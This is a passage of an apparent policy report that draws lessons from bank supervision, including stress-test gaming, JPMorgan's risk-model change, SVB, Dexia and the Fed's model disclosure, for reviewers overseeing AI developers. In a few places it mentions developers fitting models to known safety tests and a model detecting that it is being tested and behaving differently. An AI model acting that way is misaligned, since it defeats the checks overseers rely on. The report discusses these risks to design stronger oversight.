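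Niepmann and Stebunovs found a weaker version of this pattern in the real data. The banks that stood to lose most from the new scenario had changed their models most in ways that reduced projected losses. Each year's models also projected lower losses on that year's loans and scenario than the other year's models did. If banks had kept their 2014 models, their projected losses in the 2016 test would have been higher by an average of 1.7% of core capital. For the ten banks that gained most from the changes, the figure was 15%.

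Banks also improve their models for honest reasons, but those improvements would not normally match the losses each new scenario was about to cause. Investors also seem to have doubted that the loans had become safer. When the results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses most, and so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that shareholders expected lower capital requirements and higher dividends.

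Overall, the models predicted losses about as well after the changes as before, or slightly better, partly because the banks with the most optimistic models in 2014 became more realistic. Models improved more at banks with thin capital, which suggests that supervisors had checked those banks more closely. Supervisors still let large favourable changes through, even though they compared the banks' projections with their own models.

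For an AI developer, the equivalent is training towards a known test. A developer that knows which attacks a reviewer will try can train its model to refuse them while close variants still work. This can happen without any plan to cheat, because engineers who try several versions of a model and keep whichever scores best will gradually fit it to the test. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem with no equivalent in banking.

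### Estimates that fall when capital depends on them

In 2007 Germany began to let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models of each borrower's probability of default. Banks moved their loans to this system in stages, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, two banks might therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its default risk, but only one bank's estimate would determine how much capital that bank had to hold.

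Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to compare two banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default within a year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, that reduced the requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. If supervisors had used actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The bias appeared in every year up to 2012, during the recovery as well as the recession. The banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new system than on their other loans, which suggests they knew about risk their reported estimates left out.

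Behn and his co-authors found that the bias was greater in loans that banks granted after the reform. They found no sign that banks had simply lowered the risk estimates on existing loans, which did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new system. They compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Supervisors had approved the models in advance, and a search for altered records would probably have found little.

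Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a related bias in the United States. They compared the default estimates that 15 large banks gave between 2010 and 2013 for the same syndicated loans, which several banks share. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The difference between a low-capital and a high-capital bank could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%.

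The link between weak capital and low risk estimates remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as some being more optimistic lenders. It was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The weaker banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged. These results call for some caution because some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements.

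Honest lenders also disagree about risk. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large US banks and found that their default estimates for shared loans differed widely, but only a few banks were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such disagreement to credit models and private information as well as to incentives. A reviewer should therefore worry more about whether a firm's estimates are usually wrong in its favour than about how far they differ from other firms' estimates.

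### JPMorgan's new risk model

Academic researchers had to infer banks' motives from statistics, but US Senate investigators could read one bank's emails. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The losses came from credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. In the first three months of that year, the office increased the portfolio's face value from $51 billion to $157 billion.

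JPMorgan set its own limits on value-at-risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The limit was $95 million for its Chief Investment Office and $125 million for the whole bank. On 16 January, the office's trades pushed both over their limits. A week later, chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. According to the request they approved, a new model would soon cut the office's value-at-risk by 44%.

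The bank approved the model on 30 January, and the office's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million even though the office sold no contracts. By 6 April it was $68 million, but under the old model it would have been $192 million, twice the office's limit.

JPMorgan's internal reviewers had found mathematical and operational problems in the new model and asked for plans to fix them, but the developers never completed the fixes. The bank skipped the usual several months of running the new model alongside the old one, although the new model depended on error-prone manual data entry and contained mistakes in its formulas. It also ignored a recommendation to lower the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model. On 10 May it went back to the old model.

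The staff involved seem to have believed that the old model overstated risk, and the bank denied changing it to give traders more room. But emails sent while the office was over its limit described the new model as the main solution. A December 2011 plan had also proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, more than half of it by changing models. Dimon later told Congress that the new value-at-risk model had let the traders take more risk and "contributed to what happened".

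The emails about another calculation show the motive more plainly. In March, the office's head of quantitative analysis proposed dividing trades between two capital formulas to produce the lowest total. A colleague who worked on the bank's models warned him in a recorded call to "not put these things in email". The bank then let him choose the initial split, but trades could not move between the formulas afterwards.

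### What the OCC knew about the model

The new model should have required approval from the OCC, the bank's main supervisor, but JPMorgan did not obtain it. In routine emails, the bank told the OCC that the office had put the bank over its limit for four days in a row, and that a coming new model would cut the office's value-at-risk by 44%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that the OCC asked about any of this at the time. The bank mentioned the change again at a meeting on 1 March, and the OCC's notes record no questions.

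JPMorgan also misled its supervisor. In late January it told the OCC it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then enlarged it. It left data on the office out of some reports and did not deliver others. The OCC, which regarded the office as low risk, did not notice the missing reports until newspapers wrote about the trades in April. Better disclosure would have helped, but the OCC already had enough information in January to ask how the bank could halve its risk overnight.

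An AI developer could likewise replace a test soon after its model failed it and argue, perhaps correctly, that the old test was too harsh.

A developer could also avoid review by splitting one large change into several small ones. If it needed permission only for updates that raise its model's success rate on cyberattack tasks by 5 percentage points or more, five updates of 4 points each would take the rate from 20% to 40% without a review. EU rules forbid banks from splitting changes this way, but a developer that updates its model every month may have an honest reason for each step. The reviewer could avoid arguing about motives by comparing each update with the last version it approved. The second update would then be 8 points above that version and would need permission.

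### Choosing the reviewer

Some banks can also influence who reviews them. Three US agencies adopted similar rules requiring banks to run their own stress tests, but applied them differently. Between late 2012 and July 2016, according to GAO, the OCC gave banks 16 extensions and exempted three firms for at least one year. The Federal Reserve gave five extensions and the FDIC two, and neither exempted anyone. GAO warned that uneven treatment could put some banks at a disadvantage, and noted that a bank can change its charter to get a supervisor it expects to be less strict.

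This is weak evidence of gaming. The three exempt firms belonged to larger groups that had to run stress tests anyway, and many of the extensions went to banks that had never done a stress test for a supervisor. Banks could change charter to escape stress tests, but that doesn't show that they do.

There is stronger evidence that supervisors differ even when they apply the same rules. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied state-chartered banks that state and federal supervisors examine in turn. The law fixes the rotation, so a bank cannot choose which supervisor comes next. According to an earlier version of the paper, federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal supervision. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, but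 the fixed rotation does not apply to this comparison between states, so other differences between them could explain the result.

An AI developer could first release a model in a country that requires only disclosure, win customers there, and then ask a stricter country to admit a product that people already want. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the stricter country can still order it to block local users. But if the developer publishes the weights in any country, people in other countries can copy them, so the country with the lightest review in effect decides for all the others.

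Developers may also be able to choose their assessors. The *FRONTIER Act* would have very large developers hire licensed outside organisations, and an assessor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A reviewer could instead assign assessors in rotation, as US law does with bank supervisors. Rotation would prevent a developer from keeping the same lenient assessor indefinitely, though it would not make that assessor stricter.

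### Independent models, comparisons and surprise

The Federal Reserve's main protection was to run its own models, so a bank could not improve its result in the official test by adjusting its own formulas. But the Federal Reserve still depended on the bank's data and on a single scenario. It also kept many details of its models private to make them harder to game, a practice banks have long disputed.

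A reviewer of AI models could similarly write its own tests and keep them private. This would be harder than keeping a stress test model private, because the reviewer has to put its questions to the AI model. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to record the questions. The reviewer would need to run the model on computers it controls or replace its questions after each use.

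Comparing firms can expose an unusually low estimate, as it did with syndicated loans. But Plosser and Santos warn that a bank being compared with others may report what it expects them to report rather than what it believes. If all the banks lower their estimates together, none will stand out.

AI developers have no shared loans to compare, but a reviewer could give them all the same model to assess. Suppose four of five developers find that a model with published weights can carry out a certain cyberattack, and the fifth finds that it cannot. The fifth developer's methods are probably weak, so the reviewer should give less weight to its reassuring results about its own model. The reviewer would need to choose a model whose abilities were not well known, or the developers could copy the expected answer.

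Surprise can prevent a firm from preparing for a particular test. The Federal Reserve tested banks on positions they held before it published its scenarios, so a bank could not improve its result by selling the loans that a scenario would hit hardest. But a new scenario is not much of a surprise if its results resemble earlier ones. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research showing that banks' projected losses in the 2013 US test were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014. They also cite research finding that the more sophisticated banks learned to predict their results and kept less spare capital. An AI reviewer that changed only the wording of its questions each year would have the same problem, so it would also need to change the kinds of attack it tries.

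After the JPMorgan losses, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that supervisors investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk or required capital. An AI reviewer could apply the same rule to safety tests. A developer that replaced a test would have to run both versions on the same model and submit both results. If 6% of attacks succeeded in the old test and 3% in the new one, the reviewer would ask why before accepting the change. If the new test proved more accurate, the reviewer could adopt it but would also reconsider the pass mark, which it had set for the old test.

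## Approved banks that failed, and control after sign-off

A bank can pass a review honestly and still collapse, because supervisors test it against particular risks on a particular date. Two European banks failed after passing official stress tests, and a large American bank failed before its first stress test.

| Bank | Last official test with a pass mark | Capital ratio under stress | Pass mark | Time until failure |
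|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexia | July 2011 | 10.4% | 5% | About three months |
| Banco Popular | October 2014 | 7.6% | 5.5% | 31 months |
| Silicon Valley Bank | None; first due in 2024 | – | – | – |

### Dexia

Dexia was a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments. In July 2011 the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011) reported that a severe downturn would lower Dexia's core capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still more than twice the benchmark. On 20 October, Belgium bought the group's Belgian arm for €4 billion as part of a rescue.

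The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December 2012 on State aid SA.33760* (2014) describes how Dexia became unable to fund itself. Investors distrusted the bank because it had lent heavily to governments that might not repay. Interest rates fell sharply that summer, so Dexia had to post at least €5 billion of extra collateral on contracts it used to hedge its loans. After a rating agency downgraded the Belgian arm on 3 October, customers withdrew several hundred million euros within a week. The stress test had measured how much capital Dexia would have left after losses, but not whether lenders would keep lending to it.

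A Commission spokesperson defended the test by saying that government debt markets had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). That is true, but the Commission also had a warning from another source. It had approved an earlier rescue of Dexia in February 2010 with many conditions, and an independent trustee checked every six months whether the bank was meeting them.

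The trustee reported three breaches in November 2010. In April 2011 he reported that Dexia's stable funding was below the required 40% and that its balance sheet was more than €10 billion over its ceiling. He found further breaches in September. The Commission did not open a formal investigation citing the breaches until December 2011, two months after the rescue. About six months before the rescue, the trustee had identified the weakness that brought Dexia down, but his reports had no automatic consequence.

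### Banco Popular

Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, last took a stress test with a pass mark in 2014. Its capital ratio under stress was 7.6% (EBA, *Results of 2014 EU-wide stress test*, 2014), above the pass mark of 5.5% (Banco de España, 2014). The next test had no pass mark (EBA, *2016 EU-wide stress test results*, 2016), so the bank could not pass or fail it, although people sometimes say it passed. Its ratio in that test was 7.01%, the lowest in Spain and the third lowest of the 51 banks tested.

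Banco Popular Español ran out of cash on 6 June 2017. Depositors had been leaving for months, after the bank reported a €3.5 billion loss for 2016, corrected its accounts and announced that it might need new capital or a buyer. But its ratios still looked sound. The ECB's *‘Failing or Likely to Fail’ Assessment of Banco Popular Español* (2017) gives a capital ratio of 10.02% at the end of March, above the required 7.875%. Mesnard, Margerit and Magnus (2017) report in *The resolution of Banco Popular* that the bank also held far more liquid assets at the end of 2016 than the rules required.

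A provisional valuation then put the bank's worth at between minus €2 billion and minus €8.2 billion, and the authorities sold it to Santander for one euro. The gap arose largely from the bank's €37 billion of bad loans and repossessed property, since the accuracy of a capital ratio depends on the values a bank puts on its assets. An audit had also found that the bank lent clients money to buy its new shares in 2016, so some of the capital it raised that year had come from the bank.

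Nouy (2017), who chaired the ECB's supervisory board, replied to critics that the 2016 test was not meant to predict a run on a single bank, and pointed out that the ECB had used the poor result when it set Popular's capital requirement. Popular's position near the bottom of the list was a more useful warning than a pass alone would have been. This is a reason for an AI reviewer to publish detailed results along with its decision.

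The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test left out certain risky banks and that its scenarios gave too little weight to some dangers to the whole financial system.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March.

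SVB became subject to the Federal Reserve's stress test when it passed $100 billion of assets in June 2021, but the rules allowed a long transition. An earlier test might not have helped, because interest rates fell or stayed close to zero in the severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023, while SVB's losses came from rising rates. In 2016, GAO had criticised the test's reliance on one severe scenario.

Liquidity rules would probably have mattered more. In its review of SVB's failure, the Federal Reserve calculated that under the rules in force before it relaxed them in 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

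Supervisors had found many of the bank's problems:

- **November 2021:** they issued six findings on how it managed liquidity.
- **May 2022:** they issued three more, on its board, its risk management and its internal audit.
- **August 2022:** they downgraded its management but still rated its liquidity satisfactory.
- **November 2022:** they told it that its models of interest rate risk were unreliable.

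When SVB failed, it had 31 open findings on its safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noticed faults in how it handled interest rate risk in three annual examinations from 2020, but at first gave only advice. The bank had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breaches by changing its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, much as JPMorgan had used a new model to get back under its limit.

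### Why supervisors did not act

SVB's recent good rating made it harder for supervisors to downgrade the bank. A new, larger team took over its supervision in 2021 and soon found basic faults in its liquidity management. But the previous team had just rated the bank satisfactory, and staff doubted they could reasonably change the rating so quickly. Washington gave them six more months to gather support for a downgrade.

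According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors were also less concerned about SVB because its profits were strong and its weak controls had not yet caused losses. An AI reviewer could make the same mistake with a developer whose monitoring is poor but whose models have not yet caused serious harm.

Even after supervisors decided to act, they spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to fix its faults, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Regional supervisors usually sought consensus with staff in Washington before changing a rating, and they needed the Washington staff's approval for enforcement action against a bank of this size.

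Staff told the review that they had also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 they dropped a planned agreement on SVB's information technology because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The review found no written policy behind this pressure. Michael Barr, who led the review, also had an interest in its conclusions, because he was assigning part of the blame to changes made under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. But the dropped agreement and the seven months of drafting are facts regardless of who was right about the policy.

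### Evidence that the tests helped

These failures show that passing does not guarantee that a bank is safe, but supervisors could still have made banks safer on average. The Federal Reserve reported that the 33 banks in its 2016 review had raised their common equity by more than $700 billion between early 2009 and early 2016, from 5.5% to 12.2% of risk-weighted assets. The increase looks larger because it is measured from close to the worst point of the crisis, and the tests were only one of several causes.

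Studies that compare tested with untested banks are more informative. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks reduced their lending, particularly to risky borrowers, and charged more for loans. That is what one would expect if the tests made banks more careful, and it counts against the theory that banks took more risk because passing made a government rescue seem more likely.

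*Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) compares banks by how much the tests affected their capital needs. The most affected banks moved small business lending from riskier areas to safer ones and raised interest rates. Total lending did not fall, because smaller banks outside the tests took over some of the business. The tests therefore reduced risk at the banks they covered, but part of it moved to banks with less supervision. A veto that covers only the largest AI developers could have a similar effect if their customers turned to smaller developers for whatever the reviewer had blocked.

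### When a bank must file again

A supervisor's non-objection to a capital plan covered a year, but it could lapse sooner. Under the Federal Reserve's 2019 instructions, a bank had to file a new plan if it found that its risks, finances or corporate structure had changed or would change materially. The Federal Reserve could also require a new plan even if the bank had not changed, for example because the economic outlook had worsened or the scenarios no longer suited the bank's business.

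In June 2020, the Federal Reserve required all the large banks to submit new capital plans because the pandemic had made their existing ones obsolete. It also barred them from buying back shares for a quarter and capped their dividends while they prepared the new plans.

An AI reviewer would also need to be able to reopen a decision both when the developer changes the model and when an unchanged model becomes more dangerous. For example, someone may publish a new way around the model's safeguards, or another company may sell a tool that lets it control industrial equipment. A reviewer that had to wait for the developer to make a change could do nothing in either case.

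### Re-inspecting approved risk models

The European Central Bank (ECB) has carried out the largest known re-examination of systems that supervisors had already approved. When it took over supervision of the euro area's biggest banks in November 2014, it inherited risk models that national supervisors had approved under differing interpretations of the same law. It began reviewing them in 2016. The ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019, according to its report *Taming internal models* (2021).

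The inspectors recorded more than 5,000 faults. The ECB estimated that about a third had a material effect on a bank's required capital or on how it governed and controlled its risks. It issued more than 250 decisions ordering the banks to fix faults, and gave them 12 to 18 months to fix most of those that involved a breach of the law.

The banks could keep using their models in the meantime, but the ECB often made them add a safety margin, either by multiplying a bank's estimate or by setting a minimum for it. With a multiplier of 1.2, a bank that estimated that 1% of its borrowers would default would have to hold capital as though the figure were 1.2%. The bank could return to its own estimate only after repairing the model, so it had a reason to finish the work.

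The ECB (2021) announced that the review had raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models inspected. At a capital ratio of 10%, banks would need about €27.5 billion more capital to cover that increase. The banks' average capital ratio fell by about 0.7 percentage points, even though they had not lost any money.

The ECB concluded that the banks had been carrying more risk than they had estimated. Some of the increase in estimated risk may reflect the ECB's stricter reading of unclear rules, since it acknowledged that banks had lacked guidance on certain requirements. The ECB was also assessing its own project. Still, the number of faults shows that one approval is not enough for a complicated model, and that a later inspector with a common method and results from 65 banks can find faults the first inspector missed.

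An AI reviewer could use a similar safety margin. If a re-inspection found that a safeguard was weaker than the developer had claimed, the reviewer could reduce the number of requests each user may make to the model's riskiest functions until the developer fixed the safeguard. This would do less damage than a shutdown, but it would not be enough if a single request could exploit the fault.

### The growth cap on Wells Fargo

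The Federal Reserve did not object to Wells Fargo's capital plans or attach conditions to them from 2012 to 2019. For much of that time, the bank's staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank estimated in 2017 that there might be up to 3.5 million such accounts, dating back to 2009. Regulators had fined it $185 million over the practice in September 2016, yet the Federal Reserve did not object to its capital plan the following June.

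This was not a failure of the capital test, because $185 million was tiny for a bank with nearly $2 trillion of assets. But it shows that a pass is little evidence of anything outside the test. A reviewer that clears an AI model after testing its ability to carry out cyberattacks should therefore state that it has not assessed how the model treats vulnerable users.

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve used a different power and barred Wells Fargo from increasing its total assets above their level at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its governance and risk management. Wells Fargo could still serve its customers. It also agreed to replace four directors.

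The cap lasted more than seven years, and Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) called it an unprecedented punishment. To have it lifted, Wells Fargo had to make its board more effective and improve its compliance and operational risk programmes across the firm. The order also required an independent third party to review the work (Wells Fargo, 2025). The Federal Reserve (2025) then made its own assessment before removing the cap on 3 June 2025. It left the rest of the 2018 order in force.

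The case covers only one bank, so it cannot show how well growth caps work in general. House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed several penalties the bank had incurred since 2018, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in the best interest of its investment clients. Still, the cap had an advantage over a fine because it cost the bank more the longer the repairs took, and over a veto on payouts because shareholders never recovered the growth they had missed.

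A reviewer could cap the number of customers who use a developer's models, or the computing power that serves them, without cutting off anyone who already depends on them. Such a cap would constrain the developer much sooner than Wells Fargo's cap constrained the bank. If demand for the developer's models doubled every six months, a one-year cap would leave it with a quarter of the business it could otherwise have had. But a cap on customers would not limit how the developer uses its models internally.

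### New limits on examiners' criticism

Supervisors control a bank between formal decisions mainly through findings like those at SVB. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting these findings to practices that break the law or could reasonably be expected to cause material harm to a bank's financial condition. That autumn the Federal Reserve also told its examiners to focus on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documentation.

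Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has asked the agencies to scrap their recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Both sides can use SVB as evidence. Supporters of the new policies point out that SVB's examiners issued dozens of findings, many about governance and process, but until late 2022 gave little attention to the interest rate losses that would cause the bank to fail. A shorter list of more serious findings might have made the danger clearer.

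But the new standard would have been hard to meet when action would have helped most. In 2021 SVB was profitable and growing, and an examiner could have shown that its controls were weak but not that they were likely to cause the bank material harm. Supervisors can set priorities without proving harm first. A reviewer of AI models would have even more need to criticise weak controls early, because it would have less history with which to prove that a given weakness leads to disaster.

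### Cutting off access and recalling weights

A reviewer's power after release depends mostly on where the model runs. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter in June. Withdrawal disrupts customers' work, some of it important, so a reviewer should require the developer to keep an older approved model available as a replacement.

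A developer cannot withdraw published weights in the same way. A government could order websites to delete the files and cloud companies to stop hosting them. That would make the model less convenient to obtain but would not erase the copies people already had. The European Commission's power to order a recall would therefore have little effect after weights were published, or after someone stole weights the developer never meant to publish.

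The events of June showed one benefit of publication, which is that no sudden order can take a published model away from the people who rely on it. But the reviewer gets only one decision, so it would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, with tools that users might add, and after further training on dangerous subjects. It could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for six months first. Any misuse in that period would inform the decision on whether to release the weights.

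### Who gives the order to stop

OpenAI's account of how it manages frontier risk says the company has built a central system that can stop a model's output in any given job within 35 seconds of a halt order. Bank supervisors can't do anything nearly that fast. But SVB's supervisors lost time deciding rather than carrying out a decision, and a fast halt system is of little use if officials debate for seven months whether to use it.

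The approval should therefore state the conditions for a halt. It might name an official at the reviewer and a manager at the developer, either of whom could suspend a function for 72 hours without anyone else's consent. A longer suspension would need a fuller decision with written reasons. The 72-hour limit would reduce the damage from a false alarm and give the official and the manager less reason to hesitate.

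The developer should also have to rehearse shutting down the model. In 2022, SVB did not test whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, and it lacked the necessary arrangements when it needed the money. A developer that has never shut down a widely used model may likewise discover during an emergency that a partner company is running a copy on servers the shutdown switch does not reach.

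### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, a reviewer can check whether the assumptions behind its approval still hold. Suppose a developer predicted one successful misuse per million sessions, and its model handles 100 million sessions a month. The reviewer would expect about 100 cases a month. With random variation, the count would usually fall between 80 and 120, so 300 cases would need an explanation.

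A rise in reported misuse might have a harmless explanation, since a developer that gets better at detecting misuse will count more of it. If the reviewer punished every increase, developers would have a reason not to look for misuse. The reviewer could distinguish better detection from weaker safeguards by sending its own disguised attacks through the public service each month. If the same share of them succeeded as before, the rise probably came from better detection.

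Incident reports include cases that statistics miss. California already requires them and New York soon will, but a developer can report only what it notices. Outsiders found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, so a reviewer should also take reports directly from customers, researchers and rival companies. Dexia's trustee and SVB's examiners show that the reviewer must then act on those reports. Each serious finding could carry a deadline and a penalty set in advance, such as a ban on new customers. If the developer missed the deadline, the penalty would take effect unless the reviewer gave written reasons for an extension.

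### Expiry dates

If an approval lasts until someone revokes it, the reviewer has to collect enough evidence to change its mind. SVB's new supervisors, who had inherited a good rating, were in that position. If the approval expires after 12 months, the developer has to show the model is still safe, and officials can refuse to renew the approval without having to admit they were wrong the first time.

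Renewal would take less work than a first review. If all 20 major releases in the middle staffing estimate above came up for renewal a year later, and each renewal took 10 person-weeks instead of 30, the reviewer would need about six people, including managers and support staff, in addition to the original 87.

If an approval expires because an official is behind schedule, users should not all lose access overnight. The developer could be required to stop accepting new customers immediately but allowed to serve existing ones for 60 days while they move to another model, unless the reviewer had found a danger that justified a faster stop. If the weights had been published, expiry could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

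## Secrecy, appeals and political pressure

A bank that knows exactly how its supervisor will test it can adjust its business to pass without becoming safer. If the supervisor keeps the test secret, the bank cannot show that a bad result came from a faulty test, and outsiders cannot tell whether the supervisor treated the bank the same as its rivals. The Federal Reserve kept many details of its stress test secret for more than a decade, but in 2025 it published its models in full.

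### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models private

The Federal Reserve had long published its scenarios and each bank's results, but it described its models only in outline. Its *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2017) warns that with full disclosure, banks could change their businesses in ways that improve their results but leave their risks the same.

Suppose a published model projects that two kinds of loan will each lose 5% in a recession, while a bank knows that one kind will lose about 4% and the other about 6%. The bank moves $10 billion from the safer kind to the riskier one, which pays more interest. Its projected loss stays at $500 million, but its likely loss rises from $400 million to $600 million. If other banks make the same switch, they will all lose money on the same loans at the same time. Banks might also copy the Federal Reserve's model instead of building their own,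 which the Federal Reserve called a "model monoculture", and they would then all overlook the same risks.

Secrecy was expensive for banks. Individual firms told GAO that they held between $500 million and $15 billion of extra capital because they could not predict their results. If a bank needs capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, $15 billion would support another $150 billion in risk-weighted assets. But the extra capital also protected depositors and lenders.

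The review of banks' planning was harder still to follow. The Federal Reserve sent each bank its detailed findings in a confidential letter. When it publicly explained one objection in 2016, it cited weak risk measurement, stress testing and data systems but did not describe what was wrong with them, so other banks could not learn which practices to avoid. Federal Reserve staff told GAO that they considered their ratings and review teams internal matters. GAO pointed out that the Federal Reserve already published a description of its methods for the numerical test, even though those methods were internal too.

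In 2017 the Federal Reserve proposed a compromise. It would publish some of the important equations, the range of projected loss rates for groups of similar loans, and the projected losses on portfolios of hypothetical loans. Outside analysts could run their own models on the same portfolios and compare the results. Some commenters wanted banks alone to get extra detail, but the Federal Reserve refused because its practice was to tell banks nothing about the test that it did not also tell the public. The Federal Reserve adopted the plan in 2019.

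### The banks' lawsuit and the move to disclosure

On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its stress-test models and scenarios. The next day five business groups, including the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce, sued it in a federal court in Ohio over the way it used stress tests to set capital requirements (Bank Policy Institute, 2024). According to Banking Dive, the groups argued that the models were "adopted in secret" and produced "vacillating and unexplained" requirements.

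The groups accepted that the promised changes might resolve some or all of their complaints. They sued anyway to preserve their right to a legal challenge before a January deadline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted*. The court paused the case in 2025 at both sides' request, and they asked to extend the pause that October, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025). The threat of a ruling was enough to influence policy. Bowman said in a Federal Reserve press release (2025) that the Board had promised more openness "in an effort to avoid litigation".

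In October 2025 the Board voted 6 to 1 to propose the new system. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) covers all 21 models behind the test. With the proposal, the Federal Reserve published the models' equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, and the alternatives it had considered. Under the proposal, it would publish updated documents by 15 May each year, publish each year's scenarios for comment, and answer public comments before making any major change to a model.

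The Federal Reserve expected that outside experts would find errors in the models and that banks would plan better once they could see how a new business would affect their capital. It also had evidence from the 2009 stress test that openness could be safe. Many analysts had warned that publishing losses for individual banks would cause instability, but publication had increased confidence. Bowman also argued that it was unfair for the government to set a bank's capital requirement by a method the public could not scrutinize.

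The Federal Reserve proposed to test banks on their positions at the end of September instead of December, to make time for comments on the scenarios. If the draft scenario appears after that date, banks still cannot adjust the tested positions to fit it, but a bank that has the models can choose its loans to suit them over several years.

### Barr's objections and the final rules

Barr, who had stepped down as head of supervision in February 2025 but kept his seat on the Board, cast the only dissenting vote. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that comments would push the test in one direction, because banks would object to the parts of a model that raised their requirements and ignore the parts that underestimated their risks. He also expected banks to hold less capital above their requirements once they could predict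 their results. Firms had described this extra capital to GAO as a cost of secrecy, but Barr saw it as a protection that the public would lose.

Barr calculated that changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve estimated that the whole package would not materially change capital requirements, because its new revenue models would largely offset the effect. Barr doubted that the offset would last, since those models would rely partly on the industry's estimates. He also noted that, in the proposal, the Federal Reserve acknowledged more gaming but did not estimate how much it would reduce capital. The Federal Reserve could not make the published models secret again if the critics turned out to be right.

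Evidence from the transition gives Barr some support. In February 2026 the Board decided to keep banks' existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected that this froze requirements at outdated levels and that changes to the models had made that year's test less severe. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in June's test the largest banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since 2020. The results alone cannot show whether the banks had become stronger or the test had become easier.

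The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6 to 1, and they closely follow the proposals. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's two most recent results when it sets the buffer, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. If a bank's results implied a buffer of 3% in one year and 5% in each of the next two, its requirement would rise first to 4% and then to 5%, instead of rising two points at once. The Federal Reserve expects yearly swings in requirements to fall by about half. However, a new danger will take two years to have its full effect on a bank's requirement.

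The final rules contain one protection against gaming. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will use whichever causes the larger loss. The bank groups that had sued welcomed the rules. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the campaign group Better Markets, called the test an increasingly hollow exercise. He wants supervisors to use it flexibly to find weaknesses, not as a formula for capital.

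### What a reviewer of AI models could publish

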